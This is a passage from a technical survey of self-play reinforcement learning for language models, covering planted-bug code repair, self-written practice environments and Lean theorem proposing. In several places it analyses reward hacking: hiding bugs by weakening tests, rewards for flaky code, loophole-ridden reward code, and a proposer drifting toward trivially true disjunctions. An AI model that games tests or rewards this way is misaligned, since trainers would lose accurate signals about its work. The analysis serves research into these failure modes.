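| After acting (the adapted R-Zero) | Most common final state among the solver's attempts | 47.3 |
| After acting | The proposer's saved state | 45.8 |
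| After acting, with subtasks | The saved final and subtask states | 59.7 |

Acting first raised the score by about 18 points. Replacing the solver's vote with a saved state made no measurable difference, which is surprising because votes can be badly wrong. Perhaps a vote is fairly reliable when the task is known to be possible. Saved states helped once they were also used to score subtasks, though adding subtasks changes the tasks as well as the reward. A vote doesn't always do as well as a saved state. On ALFWorld, the adapted R-Zero reached 24.3, while the version with a saved final state reached 65.7 on a similar set of tasks.

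The tasks grew deeper and narrower over training. Between the first and last ten training steps, the average number of times a later part of a task relied on information from an earlier part rose from 0.57 to 1.13. The share of tasks involving several apps fell from 27% to 18%, despite the bonus for using more apps. Without the subtask reward, the range of tools narrowed even faster.

### Self-play SWE-RL: planting a bug and hiding it

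*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses real code repositories instead of simulated apps. A repository holds a project's code, tests and change history. The system starts from a ready-to-run copy of each project, without bug reports or instructions for running the tests. One 32-billion-parameter model, an early checkpoint of Meta's Code World Model, both proposes and solves the tasks.

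Suppose the project is a calendar library that accepts 29 February only in leap years. A round would go like this:

1. The proposer explores the repository and works out how to run the tests. It writes a script that runs them and a parser that turns the output into a list of passes and failures.
2. It removes the leap-year rule from the code, and some tests fail.
3. It deletes or loosens some of those tests, so that the damage no longer shows.
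4. The system applies both changes and deletes the project's history, which would reveal the original code.
5. The solver receives the damaged project and the test change in reverse, that is, the lines that would restore the missing tests. It has to edit the code until they pass.
6. Before scoring, the system puts back the original test files, so the solver gains nothing by tampering with them.

The reversed test change solves the problem of incomplete instructions because it specifies exactly what the repaired code must do. It comes from tests the project's own developers wrote. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model describe its bugs in ordinary language, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense and became almost identical to one another.

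If the solver fails to repair a bug, its attempt can become the starting point for a new task. These "higher-order" bugs contain the kind of mistake a model makes while trying to write correct code. The system stops after one such step to avoid repeating bugs it already has.

### Seven checks on a planted bug

A planted bug must pass all of these before the solver sees it:

- Every test file on the proposer's list exists in the original repository, and the list includes every file that the test change touches.
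- The parser reliably reports each test as passed or failed.
- On the original code, the script produces more than a set number of passing tests.
- The bug changes at least a set number of code files.
- At least a set number of tests that passed before now fail.
- Some of the failing tests pass after the proposer weakens the tests.
- Every changed file matters. The system restores one file at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass.

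The last check stops the proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant edits. But it also rejects bugs where every failing test needs repairs in two files at once, because restoring either file alone makes no test pass. Such bugs might be among the most instructive.

Unlike AZR's filter, none of the checks repeats a run to detect randomness. Wei and colleagues show that, in theory, a proposer could exploit this by planting code that fails at random, with whatever probability earns it the most reward, and scrambling the rest of the project so thoroughly that the solver can't find the cause. The proposer would keep its ideal pass rate forever, and the solver would learn nothing. A less extreme proposer could keep setting one kind of problem and adjust its length, as with ever longer multiplications. They report no such behaviour, but advise grounding the proposer in varied real code and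 not training it all the way to its best strategy.

The proposer gets −1 for a bug that fails a check and −0.8 for one that the solver always or never fixes. For a bug that the solver fixes in a share $s$ of its attempts, with $0 < s < 1$, the reward is $1 - 1.8s$. For valid tasks, these rewards are AZR's multiplied by 1.8 and then lowered by 0.8, so with eight attempts the proposer still does best with a bug that the solver fixes about one time in four.

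A version that rewarded the proposer only for passing the checks did almost as well, so targeting difficulty added little. Wei and colleagues suspect that the reward, a single noisy number, gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard.

### Results on real issues

The trained model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. The standard error on SWE-bench Verified is around 2 points, so the gain there is well beyond noise. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the model never saw in its self-play tasks. The model also stayed ahead of one trained on the same repositories with human-written issues and tests.

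Training only the solver, on a fixed set of valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play, gave a worse result than training both roles. Training only the proposer made the model worse at fixing issues. Self-play SWE-RL concludes that the supply of bugs has to keep changing as the model learns. But a model trained only on repair also misses the practice that proposing bugs gives in exploring projects, running tests and working out what each part of the code does. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of losing that practice from the effect of using a fixed set of bugs.

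The proposer's instructions also clearly mattered. When simply prompted for bugs, the proposer made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, which pass the checks but are of little use for training. Prompting it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better. The best results came from mixing that prompt with one for searching the project's history and undoing past changes.

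### Whether planted bugs resemble real ones

A test can show that a change breaks something, but not that a programmer would have made that change. Undoing an old bug fix restores a mistake that somebody made. Deleting a whole function is less realistic, because working projects are rarely missing one. The gains on real issues show that training on such bugs transfers, but not how much better realistic bugs would work.

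Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, study the question on single Python functions, where the proposer may edit correct code in any way. They built a benchmark, BugSourceBench, with four kinds of bug in the same 127 test tasks. Human annotators planted the first kind in correct solutions and made the second by editing a language model's wrong solutions. The other two are unedited mistakes that two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and gpt-oss-20b, made while trying to solve the tasks.

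With ordinary self-play, the solver got better at repairing bugs early in training and then got worse, especially on bugs that people had planted or edited. It kept improving on the proposer's own bugs, however. Choi and colleagues interpret this as drift towards bugs that are hard but unrealistic.

Their remedy uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks. The solver practises on some of them directly. The proposer gets a bonus if its edit resembles the reference edits. A separate model measures this similarity by turning code changes into lists of numbers and comparing them. The system subtracts a running average from the similarity, so the proposer gains only when its edit resembles the reference edits more than its recent ones did.

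| Kind of bug | No training | Solver only, with reference bugs | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted by people | 58.3 | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Edited by people | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen's mistakes | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss's mistakes | 7.0 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 27.9 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

The reference bugs alone don't explain the gain, because the solver-only run used them too. Adding them to self-play raised the average only to 29.5, and adding only the similarity bonus raised it to 30.9. Adding both raised it to 36.1, so they seem to correct different problems. As few as 50 reference bugs helped.

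The table gives less clear evidence about realism than the average suggests. Anchoring added just 1.3 points on bugs planted by people, which is fewer than two of the 127 tasks, while the large gains were on the models' mistakes. The "human" bugs are also synthetic, because the annotators broke correct code on purpose. The models' mistakes are arguably more natural, since they arose from attempts at the task.

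The severity of the drift is also uncertain. In the table, plain self-play still beats the untrained model on every kind of bug, although the researchers chose which checkpoint to test. In a separate comparison, plain self-play averaged 20.9, well below the untrained model, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

When the proposer was restricted to a fixed set of small code changes instead of using reference bugs, the average fell to 23.4, lower than with no training. On DebugBench, an outside collection of 1,340 buggy Python programs, anchored self-play scored 60.3 and plain self-play 58.7. When both methods also trained on DebugBench, anchored self-play's lead grew from 1.6 points to 7.6. Anchoring helps most when the reference bugs come from the same source as the bugs the model will face.

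### SWE-growth: bugs that the solver can learn from

Even a realistic bug is no use for training if the solver never fixes it. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 101 real issues, in 92 repositories, that developers had already resolved. The proposer sees the repaired project and the description of the old issue, then plants a new bug that must make the chosen tests fail while the other designated tests keep passing.

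In a preliminary study, the solver made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed all four times on 47 and succeeded all four times on 3, leaving only 13 with a mix of successes and failures for GRPO to compare. A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once, so at least a third of these were fixable.

SWE-growth uses this stronger model as a teacher. If the solver fails every attempt at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two of four, the solver trains on the teacher's repairs. The system then tests the solver again and applies GRPO to bugs that the solver now fixes sometimes, but less often than the teacher. The proposer gets a reward for each bug that is useful for either kind of training.

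The table gives results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model after three rounds. TerminalBench is a set of command-line tasks unlike anything in the training.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play SWE-RL, re-implemented | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| The same, with teacher demonstrations | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Teacher demonstrations on 6,805 other tasks | 30.8 | 9.8 |

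Each score varied by 1 to 2 points between evaluations, so the smaller differences are unreliable. The re-implementation gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, where Wei and colleagues gained 7.8. It used another model and a tiny fraction of the training, so it isn't a fair replication, but the result suggests that the method needs scale.

Training the proposer made its bugs easier. The solver fixed 24.0% of them in all four attempts, up from 8.7%, and the teacher fixed 60.0%, up from 39.1%. A reward for difficulty would have discouraged this change, but it was an improvement here because bugs that no model can fix waste time.

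Liang and colleagues don't measure whether the planted bugs look real, but their results suggest that realism may matter less than whether the solver can learn from the bugs. Their method relies on a second model, which doesn't have to be better than the solver overall. A 9-billion-parameter teacher solved slightly fewer benchmark issues than the solver but was good at different tasks, and using it raised the solver's total from 195 to 208 out of 688.

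### What working software costs, and what its tests miss

Most of the computation goes into running agents inside the software. For the Retail environment, Zhou and colleagues spent 32 hours generating tasks and 24 hours on attempts, using eight A100 graphics processors. Training took 3 hours. Self-play SWE-RL normally used 512 of the newer H100 processors, 448 of which only produced attempts. Longer runs ended in gibberish output, so more hardware alone would not have taken the training further.

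People also have to build the environments. According to Liu and colleagues, AppWorld's creators spent five months on its data. Self-play saves the work of writing training tasks, but it still needs simulated apps that can be reset to an exact starting state before every attempt, which real services seldom allow. For code, somebody has to package each project so that it runs, and Self-play SWE-RL also requires tests that finish within 90 seconds, which excludes much slow or large-scale software.

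The available software limits what the solver can learn. Zhou and colleagues found that their model mostly learned habits specific to each environment, such as asking for a customer's email address before opening an account. One model trained on all four environments scored 23.0, no better than the 23.5 from four separate models. More repositories don't guarantee broader skill either. When Liang and colleagues increased the number of starting issues from 101 to 1,000, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0 to 33.3, but the TerminalBench score fell from 17.5 to 16.1.

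Finally, every task needs a result that a test or a saved state can detect. Unit tests rarely show whether code is readable, secure or easy to extend. Self-play SWE-RL's solver also sees the tests it has to make pass again, so it could write code that passes those tests but does little else correctly. Wei and colleagues did not observe this, but suggest hiding some of the tests in future.

Comparing against a saved state can also miss unwanted changes. On AppWorld, the comparison covers only apps that the proposer changed and that are named in the request. A solver that builds the right playlist but also sends a stranger money through the payment app would get full reward.

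## SPADE: a model that programs its own practice environments

Explorer-Zero and Self-play SWE-RL need software that people have already built. In SPADE, the proposer writes the software itself. It programs a small world, the rules for acting in it, and the code that checks whether the solver has succeeded. The solver, which shares the proposer's weights, then practises in that world.

The proposer is no longer limited to existing apps and repositories, because a Python program can represent almost any task with definite rules. But the model being trained also writes the code that scores it.

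### A whole environment in one program

Each environment is a Python class with two main functions. `reset` sets up the starting state and returns the solver's first message. `step` takes the solver's action, updates the state, and returns a new message, a reward and whether the game is over. *SPADE* illustrates the format with a word-guessing game, which looks like this in simplified form:

```python
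class WordGame:
    def reset(self):
        self.target = random.choice(["spade", "trace", "lemon", "graph"])
        self.turns_left = 6
        return "Guess the five-letter word. You have six tries."

    def step(self, guess):
        self.turns_left -= 1
        feedback = compare(guess, self.target)
        won = (feedback == "GGGGG")
        reward = 1 if won else 0
        return feedback, reward, won or self.turns_left == 0
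```

The `compare` function marks each letter of a guess with G if it is in the right place, Y if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and a dash otherwise. If the word is "trace", the guess "crate" returns YGGYG, and the solver has to use that feedback to choose its next guess. The solver gets a reward of 1 if it finds the word within six tries.

The environments used in training are much longer, at around 320 lines, and a typical game lasts eight to ten turns. The proposer is instructed to include hidden information, a goal that takes several actions to reach, and partial rewards for progress. Training on games runs for 400 rounds with 24 games in each, and the proposer writes a new set every four rounds.

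### What a hint shows about difficulty

If the solver loses every time, the game may be very hard or it may be impossible, and the pass rate is zero in both cases. SPADE separates the two with a hint. After writing a game, the model reads its code and writes a few sentences of advice, which may contain the key insight but not the exact answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The difference between the average returns is the hint-based reward:

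$$\text{gap} = \bar r_{\text{with hint}} - \bar r_{\text{without hint}}$$

- If the solver has mastered the game, it wins with or without the hint, so the gap is close to zero.
- If the game is learnable, the solver often loses alone but does better with the hint, so the gap is large.
- If the game is impossible, the solver loses either way, and the gap is zero again.

In one published game, the hint revealed almost the whole pattern of probes the solver needed, and the average return rose from 0 to 1. In another, the hint narrowed the range of settings to try, and the return rose from 0.30 to 0.65.

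The idea comes from PAIRED, an earlier method for designing simulated worlds, which measured the performance gap between two separately trained agents. SPADE replaces the stronger agent with the same solver given a hint. *SPADE* also proves that if neither the proposer nor the solver can gain by changing its strategy, the solver plays every valid environment optimally. If the solver played some environment less than optimally, the proposer could earn more by setting that environment more often.

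The proof assumes that a hint always brings the solver up to the best possible performance, and that the solver can learn to play equally well without it. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose the word game allowed only one guess at a word picked at random from a dictionary. The hint "it is a suit of cards" would greatly raise the success rate, but practice would not teach the solver to guess the word without it. A large gap between the success rates with and without a hint therefore doesn't show that the solver has something to learn.

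The proposer also gets a separate payment for difficulty. If $w$ is the solver's win rate without the hint, the full reward is

$$0.6\,b(w) + 0.4\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ \text{gap})}{0.15}\right).$$

Here $b(w)$ is 1 for win rates between 40% and 60% and falls in a straight line to zero at 15% and 85%. For games that pay only 1 or 0, it works out as follows:

| Game | Wins without hint | Wins with hint | Difficulty payment | Hint payment | Total |
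|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95% | 97% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learnable | 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Winnable only with the hint | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decided by a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The last row shows a weakness, because a game that ignores the solver's actions and gives a reward half the time scores higher than one the solver can win only with help. Chance differences between the two sets of 16 plays would add another 0.13 on average. The hint reward still favours a sound game of the same difficulty.

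It is unclear how much the hint contributes. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the measured gap was below zero for long stretches, probably because some hints misled the solver, yet both models improved. The difficulty reward may account for most of that improvement.

*SPADE* compares the full reward with an older one based on how far the solver's success on a game differs from its recent average for that skill. The older reward reached 55.9 on the main benchmarks and the full reward 58.3. But no run used the difficulty term without the hint, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the full reward raised the score.

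### Documents, memory and execution checks

For each game, the proposer reads a document from a collection of 10,000 on mathematics and 5,000 on science. SPADE uses the document only as a source of ideas for the environment's subject, whereas SPICE takes a gold answer from its document. One early game came from a web post by someone who owned a car jointly with an elderly grandfather, and a late one from a physics problem about heating a gas.

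The connection is even looser for tool-use environments. Their documents are pieces of computer code, and the proposer is instructed to set the task in an everyday domain instead of the document's own subject. One fragment of Java, for example, led to a simulated bank. The document is then largely a source of random variation.

The proposer also has a memory of up to 200 earlier environments, with their skills and hint gaps. It writes variations on some of those with the largest gaps. Documents affect the subject matter, and the memory helps keep the difficulty near the limit of the solver's ability.

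The system filters games by running them. It creates the environment, calls `reset`, tries a few actions and rejects the program if it crashes, but it doesn't play the game through to a win. The proposer gets up to five attempts at each environment. About 85% of its programs ran as written, and automatic formatting repairs fixed most of the rest.

In a tool-use environment, the solver calls simulated tools, such as one that transfers money, to carry out three to five requests that arrive one at a time. Each request has a success test written by the proposer, and the solver is paid only for completing them all. These environments must pass two more checks:

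- The system runs every success test on the starting state with several random seeds, and rejects the environment if a test crashes each time.
- A language model looks for tests that no tool can satisfy, tests that are already true at the start, and tests that depend on information the solver has no way to find.

### Counting distinct environments

*SPADE* measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a collection. A separate model turns each environment's text into a list of numbers, and a matrix $K$ records how similar each pair is. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

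$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right).$$

A set of 100 identical environments scores 1, and a set of 100 with nothing in common scores 100. If the 100 environments are 25 copies each of four unrelated games, four of the eigenvalues are 0.25 and the rest are zero, so the score is 4.

Dividing by the number of environments gives 0.68 for SPADE with documents and 0.04 without them, or about 68 and 4 distinct environments in every 100. A second measure, based on the environments' wording, gave 0.53 and 0.05. With documents but no proposer training or memory, the main score was 0.70. So the variety came from the documents, and training the proposer had little effect on it.

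The run without documents had little variety from the start. Its variety score, measured on batches of 24 environments, began at about 1.6, rose to 5.2 around step 100 and fell back to about 2. Late in training, the proposer wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Over the same steps, the full system wrote games about volcanoes, blood disorders and radar, and its batches scored about 21 throughout.

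(Documents may not be enough by themselves. A fixed pool of environments written in advance scored only 0.12, and the researchers left it out of the comparison because of the different procedure. It was probably a pool that GPT-5.5, a much stronger OpenAI model, wrote from documents, but *SPADE* doesn't identify it.)

Hamish Ivison's blog post *Diversity as the bottleneck in self-play* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from failed attempts. As *SPADE* summarises it, a proposer without outside material ended up producing only a handful of near-identical programs. Rewarding diversity directly didn't solve this, because the proposer learned to exploit the rewards. Giving it outside documents worked the longest.

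*OCNR* (2026) also finds that proposers drift towards repetitive problems, but it reports that a reward for novelty reduces the drift and improves results. Its explanation is that problems have to be new to the solver, whereas earlier rewards encouraged only surface variety. This is compatible with the less favourable finding above if the success of a novelty reward depends on how hard its measure of novelty is to fool. Grounding problems in documents avoids this difficulty because the proposer gets no reward for seeming different.

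The Vendi score could miss what *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of diversity, where tasks look different but need nearly the same reasoning. It would count a volcano game and a radar game as distinct even if the solver could win both by pressing the listed buttons in order. The score is good evidence that SPADE's environments vary in subject, but weaker evidence that they vary in the skills they require.

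### Results on games and tools

The main comparison covers eight benchmarks: two maths competitions, one science test, one programming test, and four groups of computer-generated reasoning puzzles. None of them supplied training tasks. One baseline is a fixed set of games that the same model wrote before training. The other is *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), a set of 400 human-engineered environments with adjustable difficulty.

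| Qwen3 model | Before training | Fixed games by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's 8.1-point gain on the largest model is uneven across benchmarks. Scores rose by an average of 13.2 points on the four groups of puzzles, which are the most similar to the training games, and by 2.9 points on the other four benchmarks. Competition maths scores barely changed, but scores rose by 5.4 points on science questions and 4.1 on programming, so some of the benefit carried over to quite different tasks.

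SPADE's lead over RLVE grew from 1.6 points on the smallest model to 5.3 on the largest, partly because training on RLVE lowered the largest model's scores on the two maths competitions by about 4 points each. On the smaller models, RLVE did better than SPADE at competition maths.

The researchers trained the 30-billion-parameter model separately for tool use. BFCL tests calls to software functions over several turns, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and ACEBench-Agent has tasks that need several tool calls.

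| Benchmark | Before training | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 49.0 | 54.7 |
| τ²-bench | 49.0 | 52.6 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 62.0 | 75.9 |
| Average | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The gain was largest on ACEBench-Agent, whose tasks most resemble the generated ones. *SPADE* includes no matching run on a fixed set of tool-use environments, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from writing new environments during training. Some of the other groups' systems it lists score far higher on τ²-bench, at up to 61.8, but they started from different models and used different training and test procedures.

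### Variety without the right difficulty

The ablations report these gains alongside the diversity scores. All the runs use games and the 30-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on the same eight benchmarks.

| Version | Distinct environments per 100 | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 50.2 |
| Full SPADE | 68 | 58.3 |
| No memory | 69 | 53.2 |
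| No documents | 4 | 53.5 |
| No proposer training or memory | 70 | 40.5 |
| Fixed pool written by GPT-5.5 | – | 53.0 |

Removing the documents lowered the score by 4.8 points. Removing the memory lowered it by about as much but had no effect on the variety of the environments. The run with the most varied environments scored by far the worst, almost 10 points below the untrained model.

*SPADE* cautions that this run removed two things at once, the memory and the proposer's training. It scored 40.5, while the run that removed only the memory scored 53.2. So, at least without memory, training the proposer seems to matter a great deal, much more than it did in AZR.

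A lack of suitable games would explain why the solver stopped improving, but not why it got worse. Faulty scoring may be part of the reason, since random gold answers did similar damage in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

In the full system, the share of games that the solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31% over training, in contrast to the shortage in Pu and colleagues' filtered runs. The games also included fewer hints. In physics, the share that stated the governing formula in the opening message fell from 25% to 5%. Without documents or memory, scores peaked around step 111 and then declined.

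Limiting the proposer to two kinds of skill instead of six lowered the average to 53.7. The researchers also tried the method on Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model from another family, using only the reasoning puzzles. It improved in all four groups, by 2.6 to 9.6 points, so the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Qwen.

### Reward code that runs and is wrong

Running SPADE's reward code shows what reward it gives, but not whether the solver deserves it. The tests that Zhou and colleagues' proposer wrote have the same weakness.

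Even the word game's published code has a small mistake. It compares the guess with the answer only up to the length of the shorter word, so guessing "spades" wins when the answer is "spade". This is harmless, but the complete environments in the appendix have more serious faults.

In the early game about the car, the solver has to make sure it will keep the car after the grandfather dies. The reference solution has eight steps, including checking the will and consulting a lawyer. But the code gives full reward as soon as the solver asks the grandfather to transfer the title, whatever the hidden facts are, so the solver can win with a single action. The proposer's instructions explicitly forbid games that can be won this way.

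The late physics game looks far more demanding. The solver controls a gas through heating, expansion and cooling, and must establish that the total change in entropy is zero. The physics in the code is correct:

$$\tfrac{3}{2}Nk\ln 3 + Nk\ln 3 - \tfrac{5}{2}Nk\ln 3 = 0$$

But the solver never has to work this out, because the opening message lists the available actions and choosing the first four in order wins the game.

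In a tool-use environment from step 392, any tool call completes the first request, which is to find all the new high-priority support tickets. The success test only checks that the database contains two such tickets, which is true from the start. The solver couldn't have done the task properly anyway, because no tool reveals a ticket's priority. The extra checks are meant to reject both kinds of mistake, but this environment passed them.

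Success tests can also ignore part of a request. In the simulated bank, the solver must pay an invoice from a checking account, but the test verifies only that the invoice has been paid. The researchers acknowledge that their checks don't catch this.

These are a few examples, and *SPADE* doesn't report how often the rewards are wrong. A language model judged 97 to 98% of the games well-posed, but its rubric doesn't establish that the code rewards what the task describes. The benchmark gains suggest that most of the practice was useful, or at least that it helped more than the errors hurt.

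The proposer's reward discourages the most obvious faults, because a game that the solver always wins or can never win earns almost nothing. But if the solver exploits a fault about half the time, the game appears to have ideal difficulty. The hint could make this problem worse. The model writes the hint after reading the code, so the hint can point to a loophole as easily as to an insight, and the proposer would then be rewarded for a loophole that the solver hadn't yet found.

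Stricter tests, such as the example solutions and failure cases that Zhou and colleagues required, could catch some of these faults. SPADE's games include a reference solution, but the checks the paper describes don't run it. Trying each listed action once would expose the fault in the car game, and making an irrelevant tool call would expose the one in the support desk. Neither test would show that the physics game requires no physics.

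Writing the environment also removes a safeguard that real software provides, because a repository's behavior doesn't depend on the proposer's errors. In SPADE's car game, whether a surviving co-owner inherits the car depends on a random number in the code, not on any actual law. A proposer that got entropy wrong could build the mistake into the physics game, and the solver would learn it through practice. This could happen even if the document contained the correct formula, because none of the checks compares the finished program with the document.

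## Self-Guided Self-Play: theorem tasks that are valid but not useful

SPADE's reward code can give the solver credit for work it hasn't done. In formal theorem proving, a proof checker such as Lean prevents this by rejecting every proof with a wrong step. But *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) found that self-play can stall even when Lean checks the proofs. Over long runs, the proposer learned to write true theorems that were hard enough to earn a reward but didn't help the solver prove anything else.

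### What Lean certifies

In Lean, a theorem's statement and its proof are both code:

```lean
theorem two_squares (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The first line states that 2ab is never more than a² + b² for real numbers. The second tells Lean to derive this from the fact that (a − b)² is never negative. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

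In self-play, the proposer writes only the statement and the solver has to find a proof, so no gold answer is needed. Every attempt to prove a false statement fails, so the proposer gets no reward for it and the solver can't learn a mistake from it.

Lean's guarantee covers only the statement as written. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they also had to confirm that the code proved the right theorem. They compared its statement with one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists further checks, including that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three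 standard axioms. None of these checks required anyone to understand the proof, and KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody yet did.

Lean also doesn't measure a theorem's worth. It accepts a proof that 7 × 13 = 91 just as it would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem that assumes both x < 0 and x > 1 can also be proved, whatever its conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction.

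The self-play experiments below use small open models, so they are evidence about setting tasks, not about the limits of AI in mathematics. Far stronger systems were already proving major open problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), for example, describes OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which the company wrote out fully in Lean.

### Self-play aimed at unsolved theorems

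Bailey and colleagues start with 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, and try to prove as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), has a solver, a proposer and a third role, the Guide. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. Each round goes like this:

1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
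2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of one half or less.
4. The Guide scores each new theorem, and the proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty reward.

The difficulty reward is 1 minus the pass rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds or the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch.

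### True statements that teach little

Bailey and colleagues also ran the system without the Guide. After about 4 million model outputs, the proposer began writing many more theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver didn't prove more targets as a result. More than 80% of the new theorems ended in a disjunction, a list of claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The new theorems' conclusions had also become nearly ten times as long as the targets'.

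In one published comparison, both versions of the system wrote a theorem for the same target, which concerns the lengths of a figure's sides. In round 195, the full system wrote a related theorem that assumes the sides are in order of length, a case that the target's proof needs. The version without the Guide wrote a convoluted string of alternatives. This invented statement has the same fault:

```lean
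theorem tangled (a b c : ℝ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a + b < c ∨ a * b * c = 1 ∨ 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 ∨ c ^ 3 < a - b := by
  sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof. A disjunction is true if any one of its claims is true. Here the third claim always holds because it is the earlier theorem about squares. The other three can all be false, and the assumptions that a, b and c are positive are unnecessary.

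A solver that picks the third claim will finish quickly, while one that tries to prove the first will fail. The statement can therefore have a low pass rate even though the mathematics is easy. This is probably why such theorems are rewarded, although Bailey and colleagues don't analyse the cause. Every theorem the solver trained on was valid, unlike in Pu and colleagues' unfiltered runs.

### How the Guide scores a theorem

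The Guide sees the target and the new theorem, and gives three grades. Relevance runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if there are unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. The score is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr),$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives zero. The tangled theorem above would therefore earn nothing.

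The formula is much stricter about complexity than about relevance. A clearly written theorem that would directly help with the target gets 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and an equally clear but unrelated theorem gets 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the solver proves the useful theorem in half of its attempts and the unrelated theorem in an eighth, each earns the proposer 3.5.

Bailey and colleagues read the theorems from a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The rule against disjunctions may therefore owe as much to the researchers as to the model's judgement of what is natural. A simple program that counted the "or" signs might have prevented much of the collapse, but the researchers don't report testing one.

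### What the Guide and the targets contribute

The main baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, with the same update rule for the solver. Bailey and colleagues count a target as solved once the solver has proved it in any round, and fit a curve to this count to estimate the share of targets the solver would eventually prove.

| Version | Estimated final share of targets solved |
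|---|---|
| Full SGS | 67.1% |
| No Guide | 65.5% |
| Proposer left untrained, no Guide | Between reinforcement learning alone and the version with no Guide |
| No Guide, and proposer doesn't see the targets | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

Full SGS has an estimated final share 7% higher than reinforcement learning alone, and it passed that baseline's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved. That comparison somewhat favors SGS, because the baseline scores zero on those targets by definition and had about half as many model outputs.

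Most of the gain comes from showing the proposer an unsolved target, and the Guide adds only 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of one run's data, the estimate varied by 1.1 points, not counting differences between runs. But the full system was ahead of the version without the Guide throughout training, so the Guide probably helps a little.

Leaving the proposer untrained also prevents the drift towards disjunctions, but the solver soon masters the kinds of theorem the proposer writes, so fewer and fewer of them are hard enough to train on. The untrained proposer was less useful than even the one that drifted.

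After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved in four attempts at each. By then, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and had trained on its successes. This is a good result for the training method, but it doesn't show that the small model is the better prover. The count also covers only the targets used in training, so it doesn't measure skill on new theorems.

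The solver's update rule matters as well. With CISPO, a method related to GRPO, the solver's attempts became almost identical, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. The proposer then had almost no reward to learn from, and SGS did no better than CISPO alone. SGS overtook *STP*, an earlier Lean self-play system by two of the same researchers, after about a million outputs. STP's proposer starts from theorems that the solver has already proved.

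The targets and the Guide's judgement both come from outside Lean. The targets are mostly human-written mathematics problems that software translated into Lean, and a bad translation can turn a true theorem into a false one. Bailey and colleagues had another model try to prove the negation of every candidate, and removed the candidates whose negations it proved. GPT-5 mini then judged about a third of the remaining 5,000 to be unprovable. The set may still contain false targets, in which case no method could solve all of it.

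### CompassPlay: rewarding the direction of learning

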